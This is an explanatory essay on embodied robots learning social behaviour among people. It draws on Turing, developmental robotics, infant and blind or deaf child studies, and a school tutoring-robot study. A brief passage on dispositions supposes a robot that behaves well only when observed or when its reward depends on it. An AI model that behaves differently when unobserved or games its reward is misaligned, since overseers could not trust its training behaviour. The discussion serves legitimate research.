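# Embodied AI and social learning: would robots that learn among people in schools and workplaces become more human-like, and at what risk?

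## What it means for an AI to learn social behaviour through a body

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot. Social learning is learning from other people by imitating them, taking instruction or correction from them, or noticing how they react. Children learn much of their social behaviour this way, and some researchers think machines could too. They think a robot that spent its days among people in a school or workplace would come to behave more like a human than a system trained on text. Others reply that a machine without something like human social drives would learn nothing from being around people, and that a robot that learns among people can also harm them.

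*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that systems trained through continuous interaction with people "could develop more naturally aligned representations embedded in human world models and values". A world model, as the paper uses the term, represents the hidden states of the environment and predicts how they change, both by themselves and in response to the agent's actions. One example is a robot that hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To comply, the robot needs to work out where the cup is, whether its arm can reach it, how to grip it without breaking anything, what the speaker intends, and what the physical and social consequences would be if the cup broke.

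Most current robots of this kind get such knowledge from language first. Developers start with a model trained on text and images, then add movement control. Pezzulo and colleagues call this training largely passive, meaning that people select the data and the learner does not gather it; interaction comes late and is brief. Infants, by contrast, handle objects and interact with people before they can speak, so they learn a word like "fragile" after they have already experienced what it describes.

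This account of how animals learn rests on a good deal of neuroscience. Pezzulo and colleagues review five sets of brain circuits, which support navigation, perceiving possible actions, exploration, regulating the body, and distinguishing the effects of one's own actions from other changes in the world. None of the five involves a robot raised among people, and they offer the suggestion about aligned representations near the end, as a possibility. They also concede that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learning may arrive at similar representations in some domains, such as space.

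They also suggest, in tension with this, that designers may need to build something analogous to human emotional and bodily systems into a machine from the outset because, they argue, care for others and respect for ethical constraints depend on those systems in humans. Much of the dispute is about whether social training is enough without them. If it is, an ordinary robot placed in a school should improve; otherwise, it should improve little or not at all.

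The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body* presents a simpler version of the proposal for a general audience. In it, a robot predicts the next appropriate action, much as a chatbot predicts the next word, and learns from smiles, frowns, raised voices and people stepping away. It suggests hospitals and schools as possible training places. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of an upbringing but drops the body. It proposes rewriting a language model's training text as the first-person experience of a single "I", who reads books, talks with a kind grandfather and meets simple ideas before hard ones. The paper offers this as food for thought and reports no experiment. Still, it raises the possibility that a machine might get any benefits of an upbringing from text, which would weaken the case for giving it a body.

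### From Turing's child machine to developmental robotics

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of simulating an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that it would be easy to program and most of the work would fall to the teacher. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Anyone who believes that social drives are innate will disagree with Turing's notebook comparison.

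Turing was undecided about whether a learning machine needed a body. His machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fetch coal, and it might have no eyes. Even if clever engineering made up for this, he joked, nobody could send it to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it". He then cited Helen Keller, who was educated although she could neither see nor hear, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He closed the paper with two routes to machine intelligence. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

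The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines* that Turing had already described, in 1948, a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but he noted that it would pose a serious danger to ordinary citizens and rejected it as too slow and impractical.

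Turing also saw that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as a language for giving orders. His own attempts to train a simple machine with "pleasure" and "pain" signals disappointed him. Proudfoot reports that the machine learned slowly and needed a great deal of teaching.

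Roboticists began to pursue the embodied approach seriously in the 1990s. Rodney Brooks's robot Cog had a head, torso, arms and hands, and many people helped train it to reach for objects and play with toys. Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet was a mechanical face with childlike features. People spoke to it in baby talk and apologised for disturbing it. From about 2001 this work was known as developmental robotics. Researchers in the field build robots that learn in stages, as infants do, and use them to test theories of development. In his profile at The Conversation, Mark Lee, who has worked in AI and robotics for forty years and wrote *How to Grow a Robot* (2020), contrasts this approach with the big data and deep learning methods of modern AI.

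This approach has produced modest results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) reviews robots that learned to share attention with a person, robot dogs that formed word meanings through language games, and robots that chose their own practice goals. It finds that researchers have typically demonstrated these mechanisms separately and over short periods. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, are sympathetic to the approach but admit that its systems do not yet surpass children younger than toddlers. The gaps they list are nonverbal communication, speech, reading and writing, which people use to teach one another. The proposal of Pezzulo and colleagues is therefore hard to judge, mainly because none of these accounts describes a robot with anything like a childhood among people.

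### How a robot could learn when to interrupt

Suppose a robot in a school has a message for a teacher who is talking to a colleague in a corridor. The robot can speak now, wait, or come back later.

A robot's actions depend on its policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into an action. Researchers write a policy as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a given the history h of everything the robot has sensed and done so far. The history matters because a single camera image can be ambiguous. Two people facing each other may have just begun a serious conversation or be saying goodbye, and the preceding half-minute helps the robot tell which.

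One way to obtain a policy is learning from demonstration. A person steers the robot through many such encounters, or carries out the errand while cameras record it, and the developers fit the policy to output similar actions in similar circumstances. Nobody has to write down what politeness consists of. But a demonstrator and a robot have different bodies, which creates what roboticists call the correspondence problem. A person with a message might catch the teacher's eye and raise an eyebrow, while a robot without a face has to achieve the same purpose differently, perhaps by stopping a little way off. *Physical AI* therefore recommends treating demonstrations as evidence about the goals and structure of an action, which the robot still has to practise with its own body.

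Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the policy by trial and error so as to raise a numerical score, the reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over time,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some invented figures show how this could produce manners. Let the robot receive 1 for delivering the message and lose 2 if the teacher frowns. Let γ be 0.9, and let the conversation end in three steps, after which the robot can deliver the message without annoying anyone. Waiting is then worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Speaking now is worth 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of a frown, and that beats waiting only if p is below about 0.14. So the robot should usually wait. Now cut the penalty for a frown from 2 to 0.2. Speaking at once is worth at least 0.8, and the best policy interrupts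 every time, even when a frown is certain.

In practice the robot would have to discover this from experience, and Turing's point about information applies here too. The robot could not tell from a frown whether it had spoken too early, spoken too loudly or stood too close. It would need many frowns in varied circumstances to find out, while a teacher could explain the mistake in one sentence if the robot understood it.

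The robot uses a language model to understand the sentence. Developers first train such a model to predict text, and now usually images and sound too, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Aydin and colleagues hold that the model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning, and the values implicit in the text, in the prediction phase, and that the later phase mostly reinforces some of these and suppresses others. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a policy built on a pretrained vision and language model and trained further to output movements. Such a robot has already learned from other people's writing before it arrives at the school, which makes it harder to tell afterwards what the school taught it.

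### Norm knowledge, social skill and disposition

"More human-like" can mean several things, and a robot might improve in one of them while staying the same in the others.

Norm knowledge is the ability to say what behaviour people would find appropriate in a situation. An experimenter could test the corridor robot for it without any movement by showing its software a video of the two teachers, asking whether someone with a routine message should interrupt, and comparing the answer with those of a panel of people.

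Social skill is doing the appropriate thing at the right moment in a live encounter. To test it, an experimenter would have to put the robot in the corridor, count how often it speaks during a pause and how often it talks over someone, and ask the teachers afterwards whether it got in their way. A robot could answer every question about the video correctly and still fail this test because the pause ended before its software finished processing it.

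A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, even when unobserved, at a disadvantage or in a new situation. A robot with a disposition to wait for people who are conversing would still wait when nobody was scoring it, when waiting meant missing a deadline on which its reward depended, and when the people were using sign language, even if all its training involved speech. A robot that waited only where frowns were likely and would reduce its reward would not have a disposition in this sense. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) draws on a literature in which human dispositions grow out of interaction, observation, rewards and sanctions, and then persist without a fresh calculation in each situation. It proposes that AI agents could acquire dispositions in the same way, with experience in a human environment shaping how they resolve conflicts between objectives.

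Good behaviour during training is consistent with either reading. Turing expected this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even while predicting its behaviour fairly well. Human-like dispositions also need not be good, since people often interrupt each other, for example.

### What "physical presence and daily interaction" contains

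Physical presence and daily interaction involve at least four elements, and a machine can have some without the others. Advocates of the proposal tend to speak of them as one thing.

A body that senses and moves lets a robot find out what its own actions do. If it rolls towards two teachers and they step back, its movement has produced evidence about how much distance people keep from it. An industrial arm working alone in a cage also has a body that senses and moves, but there are no people nearby whose reactions it could learn from.

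Live two-way exchange means that each side responds to the other as the encounter unfolds. For example, a teacher holds up a finger, the robot stops, and the teacher finishes her sentence and turns round. A chatbot has exchange without a moving body, and Turing's use of Helen Keller suggests that he thought exchange mattered more for education than a moving body did. The scripted family conversations that Aydin and colleagues propose are only a record of exchange, because the model learns to predict the lines and nobody responds to it.

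When a robot spends a long time with the same people, both it and they can remember past interactions. A robot that guides museum visitors has a body and interacts with many people, but it may never meet anyone twice. A robot in a school could learn that a particular teacher hates being interrupted before lunch, and she could still be annoyed with it for interrupting her the day before.

A robot's body can also be damaged, but this affects its learning only if damage, or an empty battery, is part of what it learns from. Pezzulo and colleagues stress that living things judge outcomes as good or bad by the effect on their own internal state, whereas engineers give machines a reward from outside. Some theorists build on this to argue that a machine would need to be vulnerable itself to care about the vulnerability of others.

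For any piece of evidence about the proposal, it therefore helps to ask which of the four ingredients it tests and whether it measures norm knowledge, social skill or disposition. Proudfoot describes research on Diego-san, a robot toddler from Javier Movellan's laboratory in San Diego. The researchers found that infants time their smiles to get the most smiling from their mothers while smiling as little as possible themselves. When the researchers programmed this timing into the robot, human observers reacted to it as they did to the infant. The experiment tested a moving face in exchange with people, and measured a small piece of social skill. Because the researchers supplied the timing themselves, the result is little evidence of what a robot would learn from being among people, and no evidence about disposition. Proudfoot doubts that such robots smile at all, since a facial shape becomes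 a smile only amid the other behaviour of someone who is, for instance, glad to see a friend.

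## How children learn social behaviour, and what the body contributes

Children ordinarily have a moving body, live exchange, lasting relationships and the possibility of injury all at once, so observing an ordinary childhood cannot show which of these social learning depends on. Researchers have therefore studied cases in which one part of this experience is missing. They sometimes remove it themselves, for instance by replacing a person with a recording, or study children who have lacked it from birth, such as children born blind. Much of this work measures something narrower than social behaviour, such as telling two consonants apart, and it is often unclear how far the results apply to manners or kindness.

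### Live people and recordings

Young infants can hear the difference between speech sounds from any language. Between six and twelve months, they get much worse at telling apart sounds that their own language does not distinguish. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether time with a foreign speaker would reverse this decline, and whether the speaker had to be there in person.

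In their first experiment, 32 American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes began twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Half of them spent the sessions with native Mandarin speakers, who read children's books, played with puppets and a toy train, made eye contact and called the infants by name. The other half did the same with English speakers. The researchers then played each infant a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one, a contrast that English lacks. Infants who turned their heads at the change got to see a mechanical toy. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After about five hours with Mandarin speakers, the Mandarin group's score was statistically indistinguishable from that of infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

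In the second experiment, another 32 infants either watched recordings of the same people with the same books and toys or heard only the audio. Neither group did better than the infants who had heard only English, although the recordings exposed them to more Mandarin than the live group had heard, roughly 50,000 syllables on average compared with 33,000.

A recording cannot respond to an infant, and it also holds the infant's attention less well. On a five-point scale, observers rated attention at 3.53 in the live Mandarin sessions, 2.79 for the films and 1.48 for sound alone. Attention is probably not the whole explanation, because the infants who watched films attended much more than those who only listened, yet learned no more. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live speaker also supplies information. When she looked at a toy while naming it, the infants tended to follow her gaze, which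 may have helped them pick out the word from the surrounding speech. However, the samples were small, and only ten of the sixteen infants in the live Mandarin group completed the sessions and the test. Live and recorded speech were also tested in separate experiments, so infants were not randomly assigned between the two.

Researchers can use video chat to separate the effect of response from that of physical presence, since the person on the screen can answer the child without being in the room. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment, published by Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff in 2014, in which an experimenter taught toddlers aged 24 to 30 months invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. She taught them in person, over video chat, or through a recording of her chatting with a different child. The children learned the verbs in person and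 over video chat but not from the recording. That would suggest that toddlers can learn verbs from someone who isn't in the room, as long as she responds to them.

However, a later experiment found conflicting evidence. *Let's Chat* (2018), by Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, tested 176 toddlers aged 24 and 30 months on a harder task, in which a speaker named an object hidden inside a container and the child had to work out from her gaze which object she meant. Both age groups learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room, but neither learned it from video, even when the speaker on the screen used the child's name and waited until the child was paying attention. The 30-month-olds also learned from an unresponsive speaker in the room, while the 24-month-olds did not. The older toddlers therefore needed the speaker to be present, but did not need her to respond. The difference in tasks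 may explain the conflict, because following a gaze to a hidden object is probably harder on a flat screen than watching an action.

The gap also seems to narrow with age. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (2020) reports no difference between live and on-screen storytime, even when the video was a recording that only paused as if it were listening. The paper also suggests that children may have to learn from experience that a person on a screen can respond to them. If so, physical presence matters most to children who have not yet learned this.

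Kuhl and colleagues recount that a young zebra finch usually needs contact with a tutor bird to learn its song. A blindfolded finch can still learn if it and the tutor can peck and groom each other. Finches also learn from recordings if they press a key to play the song themselves, so the learner's own activity seems to partly replace a companion.

### Moving and being moved

The best-known experiment on self-produced movement used kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and, through a mechanical linkage, pulled the other round in a small carrier. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw by moving. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a visual cliff, a glass surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked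 avoided the drop, while those that had ridden gave no sign of noticing it.

To check whether the passengers had failed because they were frightened or out of condition, Hein and colleagues gave a single kitten both kinds of experience in 1970. It saw through one eye while walking and through the other while riding. Later it avoided the drop when it used the eye that had been open during walking but failed when it used the other, even though its legs and temperament were the same in both tests.

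Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave passive kittens something interesting to watch, toy cars racing round a track, and let other kittens drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side from the shallow side, though neither had walked about in the light. The passive kittens in the original experiment may have paid less attention to their surroundings. Held's results with human adults were also hard to repeat. He had found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side adapted when they walked around, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair or even when they controlled the wheelchair themselves. Several later studies found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found that people adapted without moving at all.

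Self-produced movement therefore helps with some kinds of perceptual learning, but walking itself is probably not necessary. The experiments tested depth perception and hand-eye coordination and did not measure how the kittens behaved towards each other, so they are at most indirect evidence that discovering what its own actions do would help a robot learn social behaviour.

### Understanding minds without sight or without language

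Most sighted infants see faces, gestures and where people are looking long before they understand speech. If social understanding depended on seeing these things, people blind from birth should lack some of it. Psychologists usually test this by measuring theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In a typical test, a character puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, someone moves the toy, and the child says where the character will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to realise that the character falsely believes the toy is still in the box.

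*Growing up blind does not change the neural bases* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe, 2009) compared blind and sighted people while they reasoned about what others were thinking. According to MIT News, brain scans showed no difference in the regions the two groups used. Bedny and colleagues concluded that how these regions develop depends on innate factors and on experience that the brain represents without tying it to any one sense, but they could not tell how much each contributes.

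Brain scans of adults don't show how long the ability to reason about other people's minds took to develop. Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, read twenty short stories to 12 blind and 21 sighted children aged four to eleven and asked them about the characters' thoughts and motives. Blind children answered 70% correctly and sighted children 80%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added two sighted teenagers, or one sighted child just under four, to the comparison. The blind children also did not do significantly worse on questions about what a character had seen. In a separate scanning experiment with 17 blind and 114 sighted children, the relevant brain regions responded in a broadly similar way in both groups, but the pattern was weaker in the blind children. The paper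 concludes that vision helps this ability develop but is not necessary for it.

An earlier study by Brambring and Asbrock, which Richardson and colleagues describe, found a clearer delay. It used false-belief tasks based on touch and hearing so as not to disadvantage blind children. In one, a child heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending and then said what an absent friend would expect to hear. Sighted children reliably passed such tasks at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, found that totally blind children still had lower false-belief scores at ages seven to ten, though the gap varied with the children's verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* (2012) gave a more positive account and suggested that the children might have made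 up for missing visual cues by relying on language, but many of them were old enough that the study could have missed an early delay.

*Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026), a review of how the senses shape early development, reports that blind infants tend to start fewer interactions and sometimes go still when someone touches or speaks to them. Their parents often respond by being more explicit about their own feelings and intentions. A blind child may therefore be told some of what a sighted child reads from a face.

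Deaf children born to hearing parents are in almost the opposite position. They can see faces and gestures, and they live in families, but if their parents do not know a sign language, they may go years without fully sharing a language with anyone. Schick and colleagues (2007) found that such children develop theory of mind late, while deaf children who have signed since birth do about as well as hearing children. In a review of this literature, Richardson and colleagues report that the delay also appears in tasks that require no language, so misunderstanding the questions cannot fully explain it.

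Without enough language, the difficulty can last into adulthood. Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language emerged after schools brought deaf children together. Those who learned its earliest form had few signs for mental states such as knowing and believing. They did poorly on false-belief tasks that demanded little language, although they had lived among people all their lives. When they were tested again later, they had learned more of these signs and did better.

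Going without a shared language therefore seems to harm this one ability, theory of mind, more than going without sight does. This comparison doesn't test whether the body matters, because blind children still crawl into furniture, are picked up and comforted, and hear the effects of what they do. No child has ever grown up without a body, so there is no group that could provide that test. The deaf children missed conversation with people who answered them, which a book doesn't supply either, so their results don't show that text would be enough. Theory of mind is also a kind of knowledge, and having it doesn't make a child kind. A child who understands false beliefs can use that understanding to comfort a friend or to lie more convincingly.

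### Lasting care

Children in large orphanages have people around them all day, but staff change with each shift and a child may have no lasting caregiver. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, tested the effect of placing such children in families. It randomly assigned young children living in institutions in the Romanian capital either to foster families, which the project recruited and supported, or to the usual care. Random assignment mattered because adoptive families may choose healthier or livelier children, which would make family life look more beneficial than it is.

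The fostered children later had higher IQ scores on average than those assigned to the usual care. They were also more likely to form a secure attachment, meaning they sought out a particular carer when distressed and could be soothed by them. On several measures, the children who moved earliest gained most, which suggests that children especially need such care during certain periods.

The experiment is strong evidence that the change of home caused these gains, but weaker evidence about which part of the change mattered. Foster parents were constant caregivers, but they also talked to the children more, had fewer of them to look after and gave them a more varied day. The results do show that merely being among people is not the same as having a family.

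### What infants bring with them

None of the studies so far can show how much a child's own nature contributes, because all the learners were already equipped to learn from people. Kuhl's infants, for example, wanted to look at the speaker. Kuhl and colleagues cite evidence that infants copy goal-directed actions by people rather than machines.

Much of the excitement about innate social preferences came from a 2007 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered the infants both characters, most reached for the helper. Because the infants could not yet talk, many readers took the result as a sign that moral judgement begins before instruction.

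Later attempts to repeat the finding have mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, as expected by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test by ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that runs the same experiment at many sites. It tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the hill scene with characters, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison scene, where a character pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Lucca and colleagues count this as evidence against the preference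 in the hill experiment, and conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, appears later, or does not exist.

The null result does not prove that infants lack a preference for helpers. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) look back on ten years of ManyBabies projects and say they cannot tell whether the result reflects the infants, the method or something else, such as the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find a preference, using a story about a ball instead of a hill and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, but McMillan and colleagues point out that infants may look longer at something because they like it, or because they are surprised or confused. On present evidence, a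 preference for helpers is weak support for any theory about innate morality.

A different ManyBabies project had a more secure result. Across 67 laboratories, infants preferred infant-directed speech, the high-pitched, melodic way many adults talk to babies. The preference depended partly on experience, since it was stronger in infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings.

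Researchers can observe helping directly in toddlers. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) had an adult drop a clothes peg and reach for it in vain, or walk into a closed cupboard with his hands full. Many 18-month-olds picked up the peg or opened the door, without reward or praise. They did so much less often when the adult had thrown the peg down on purpose, so they were not simply fetching things for fun. Three young human-raised chimpanzees also handed over objects the adult was reaching for, but did not help reliably in more complicated situations. The experiment suggests that helping appears early and does not need a reward each time, but it cannot show whether helping is innate, because children have had a lot of social experience by 18 months.

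Raising two species in the same home comes closer to separating the effects of nature and upbringing. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee called Gua and raised her beside their baby son, Donald, for most of a year. They dressed, fed, cuddled and disciplined the two in the same way. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to spoken requests, and in some of this she was ahead of Donald at first. She never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food calls. Living with people therefore taught Gua a good deal, but it did not make her develop as a human child does. One chimpanzee and one boy are weak evidence, and since Gua's vocal tract and brain both differed from a human's, the case does not identify what she lacked. It nevertheless fits the argument that a machine needs built-in drives before an upbringing can work.

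### What a robot designer may infer from infants

Infants' failure to learn from recordings may not apply to robots. Kuhl and colleagues cite computer models that learned phonetic categories from speech, and did so better from infant-directed speech than from speech between adults. The models benefited from the sound of the speech alone. Software also does not get bored and look away from a television. If a live teacher helps an infant mainly by holding its attention, a robot may gain little from having one. But if she helps by noticing what the learner is doing and responding to it, a robot might gain a lot, because no recording made for someone else contains that response. The infant experiments do not separate these two explanations well enough to show how much of the benefit a robot would get.

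The research on deaf children supports firmer advice. A deaf child in a hearing family may have too little language despite plenty of company, and people are poor teachers when they cannot explain themselves to the learner, however much time they spend together. A robot in a school should therefore be able to ask why someone is annoyed and understand the answer. Robots built on language models have a good start here, because they absorb an enormous amount of language before they spend any time with people. No group of children is in that position, so developmental psychology cannot predict what company would add.

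The case of blind children suggests that a missing sense need not prevent social learning if other people make up for it. Parents may do that willingly for their own child. A designer who relies on teachers to do it for a robot is in effect asking the school to do part of the engineering, and a teacher with thirty pupils may be less willing to describe her feelings to a machine that cannot read her face.

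The findings on foster children are harder to apply to robots. The children may have done better partly because each could seek comfort from a particular person and get it. A robot that never needs comfort would miss whatever part of the benefit depends on that need, even if it saw the same teacher every day for years. Keeping a robot with the same few people would still have a practical use, because it could learn their habits.

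Some designers would like to build human infants' social predispositions into robots, but there is no reliable list of these yet. Infants' preference for infant-directed speech was replicated across many laboratories, but it affects whom they listen to and would not make a robot considerate. A preference for those who help others would be more useful, but this preference largely disappeared when researchers tested infants on a large scale.

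The methods used to study children may transfer to robots better than the findings. Warneken and Tomasello compared an adult who dropped something by accident with one who threw it away. An experimenter could use the same test to find out whether a robot recognises when someone needs help, and whether it interrupts an errand to help when nobody is scoring it. The history of the helper experiment also shows the risk of relying on small samples. A team that reported that one robot had become kinder after a term in one school would have less evidence than Hamlin and colleagues had in 2007.

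## Learning from a teacher's corrections in a primary school

*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that learned to tutor children in two primary schools in Plymouth, England, while an adult corrected it. This is probably the clearest case of a robot learning social behaviour in a school, because every example it learned from came from a live session with a pupil. The researchers had previously tried their method, Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies (SPARC), only in simulation and with a second robot standing in for a person.

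### Why trial and error would not do

Senft and colleagues set three requirements for a robot that learns among people. Its behaviour has to be physically and socially acceptable from the start, even if it is not always the best choice. It has to learn quickly, because each example takes someone's time. And its teacher, who is unlikely to be an engineer, has to be able to teach it with little technical knowledge and little disruption to their normal routine.

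Reinforcement learning does badly on the first two, because the robot must make many mistakes to learn. Engineers usually let the robot make these mistakes in a simulator, but no simulator reproduces children's behaviour well enough. Mistakes with real people are also hard to undo, because a person who stops trusting a robot may never trust it again.

Learning from demonstration avoids most of these mistakes, but researchers who had used it for social behaviour mostly recorded demonstrations first and fitted the policy afterwards. If a teacher then noticed the robot doing something wrong, an engineer would have to fix it, so this approach fails the third requirement.

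### How the teacher and the robot shared control

The robot, a small humanoid called NAO, sat across a large touchscreen from one child at a time. The screen showed a game about food webs with ten animals, which lost energy and died unless the child dragged them to something they could eat. A round ended when three animals had run out of energy. The robot's job was to help the child keep the animals alive.

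Engineers gave the robot 655 possible actions of seven types. It could move an animal close to its food as a hint, move it all the way there, move it away from something unsuitable, draw attention to an item, remind the child of the rules, congratulate the child, or offer encouragement. The total is large because moving the mouse towards the wheat and moving the frog towards the fly count as different actions. The software represented each moment of the game as 210 numbers between 0 and 1, which covered things such as each animal's energy, the distances between items, and how recently the child or the robot had touched something.

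The teacher sat out of the child's view with a tablet that showed the same game and had buttons for the robot's actions. At first the robot helped only when she selected an action. Once she had selected a few, the program began to propose actions on her tablet. She could confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose something else, and if she did nothing, the robot carried it out after a short delay. The researchers hoped she would have less to do as the proposals improved.

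The program used instance-based learning, which means it stored examples and compared new situations with them. Each example contained an action, the part of the situation that mattered for it, and a reward. The reward was 1 if the teacher selected or confirmed the action and −1 if she cancelled it. If she replaced a proposed action with another, the program stored only the replacement.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this lets the program time its actions. A single number jumps to 1 when the child feeds an animal and then fades towards 0. The program has stored three examples, in which the teacher congratulated the child when the number was 0.9, cancelled a congratulation at 0.3 and encouraged the child at 0.2. To judge an action, the program finds the closest stored example of that action and multiplies that example's reward by the similarity between the two situations,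 which is 1 minus the difference between their numbers.

Suppose the number is now 0.8. The closest congratulation is the one at 0.9, so congratulating scores 0.9, encouraging scores only 0.4, and the program proposes a congratulation. A few seconds later the number has faded to 0.4. The closest congratulation is now the cancelled one, so congratulating scores −0.9, encouraging scores 0.8, and the program proposes encouragement. The program makes this switch without anyone having written a rule about how soon after a success to praise a child.

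Comparing situations across all 210 numbers could easily go wrong. Two moments might be alike in everything that matters for a congratulation and still look very different because the wolf is in another corner of the screen. The teacher therefore marked on her tablet which items were relevant to the action she was choosing, and the program compared situations using only those items. This gave her something like one of Turing's "unemotional" channels, although she still could not tell the robot why she had cancelled an action.

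Senft and colleagues published a log of one minute with the 23rd of the 25 children who took part in the training. These are five of the robot's eight proposals in that minute.

| Time | What had just happened | Robot's proposal | Teacher's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 s | The frog ate a fly | Congratulate | Told it to wait, then chose a congratulation herself at 9.1 s |
| 14.6 s | The fly ate an apple | Encourage | Confirmed |
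| 20.6 s | The snake ate a bird, then failed to eat wheat | Congratulate | Moved the dragonfly towards the fly instead |
| 38.3 s | The child picked up the grasshopper | Congratulate | Moved the mouse towards the wheat instead |
| 51.4 s | The mouse ate the wheat | Congratulate | Confirmed |

In the first line, the program proposed the right action about two and a half seconds earlier than the teacher wanted. The hint about the mouse worked, though the child tried a butterfly before feeding the mouse. The teacher confirmed only two of the eight proposals, even though the training was nearly over. This minute may not be typical, but the totals for all 25 sessions also show that she never came to accept more of the program's proposals.

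### What happened with 75 children

The children were eight to ten years old and came from five classes. The researchers compared three groups of 25. One group had the supervised robot, which learned from the teacher during the sessions. The second had the autonomous robot, which used the finished policy with nobody correcting it. The third had a passive robot, which gave instructions at the start and then no help. Each child played four rounds and took a test on food webs before the first round, halfway through and at the end. The autonomous sessions had to come after the supervised ones, but the researchers chose at random which child came next.

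Madeleine Bartlett, a psychology PhD student rather than a schoolteacher, did all the teaching. She knew little about machine learning and did not know which hypotheses the study was testing, though she later became one of the paper's authors. Her 25 sessions totaled a little over three hours.

The researchers first checked whether the autonomous robot behaved as it had under Bartlett's control. It used the same kinds of action. For example, Bartlett had the robot hint at a pairing by moving an animal close to its food but never all the way, and the autonomous robot never moved one all the way either. Each type of action tended to come at a characteristic interval after the child last fed an animal, and the researchers found evidence that these intervals were also the same with and without Bartlett in charge.

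The autonomous robot gave congratulations, encouragements, reminders of the rules and hints at different frequencies from Bartlett. The evidence was inconclusive only for drawing attention. Senft and colleagues suspect the learning method caused the differences, because a few stored examples can determine many of the robot's choices. Another possible reason is that Bartlett kept cancelling proposals to the end, whereas nobody cancelled any for the autonomous robot.

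These comparisons are fairly coarse because they count actions and measure the time since one kind of event. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out much of how actions depended on the situation. For example, a robot could match Bartlett's average timing and still congratulate a child who had just lost interest.

Children played better with a robot that helped. In the first round, children with the passive robot found an average of 7.7 of the 25 correct pairings, compared with 10.1 for those with the supervised robot and 10.2 for those with the autonomous one. By the fourth round the gap had narrowed, with averages of 9.8, 11.2 and 10.9 respectively. In his doctoral thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, Senft (2018) puts the improvement in the game measures at 10 to 30%. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because a robot that pushes the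 mouse towards the wheat largely gives the child the answer.

The evidence on how long children kept the animals alive was weaker. First rounds lasted 1.6 minutes with the passive robot, 1.91 with the supervised robot and 1.83 with the autonomous one. The comparison of all three groups was inconclusive, but children with the supervised robot did clearly better than those with the passive one when the researchers compared the two groups directly.

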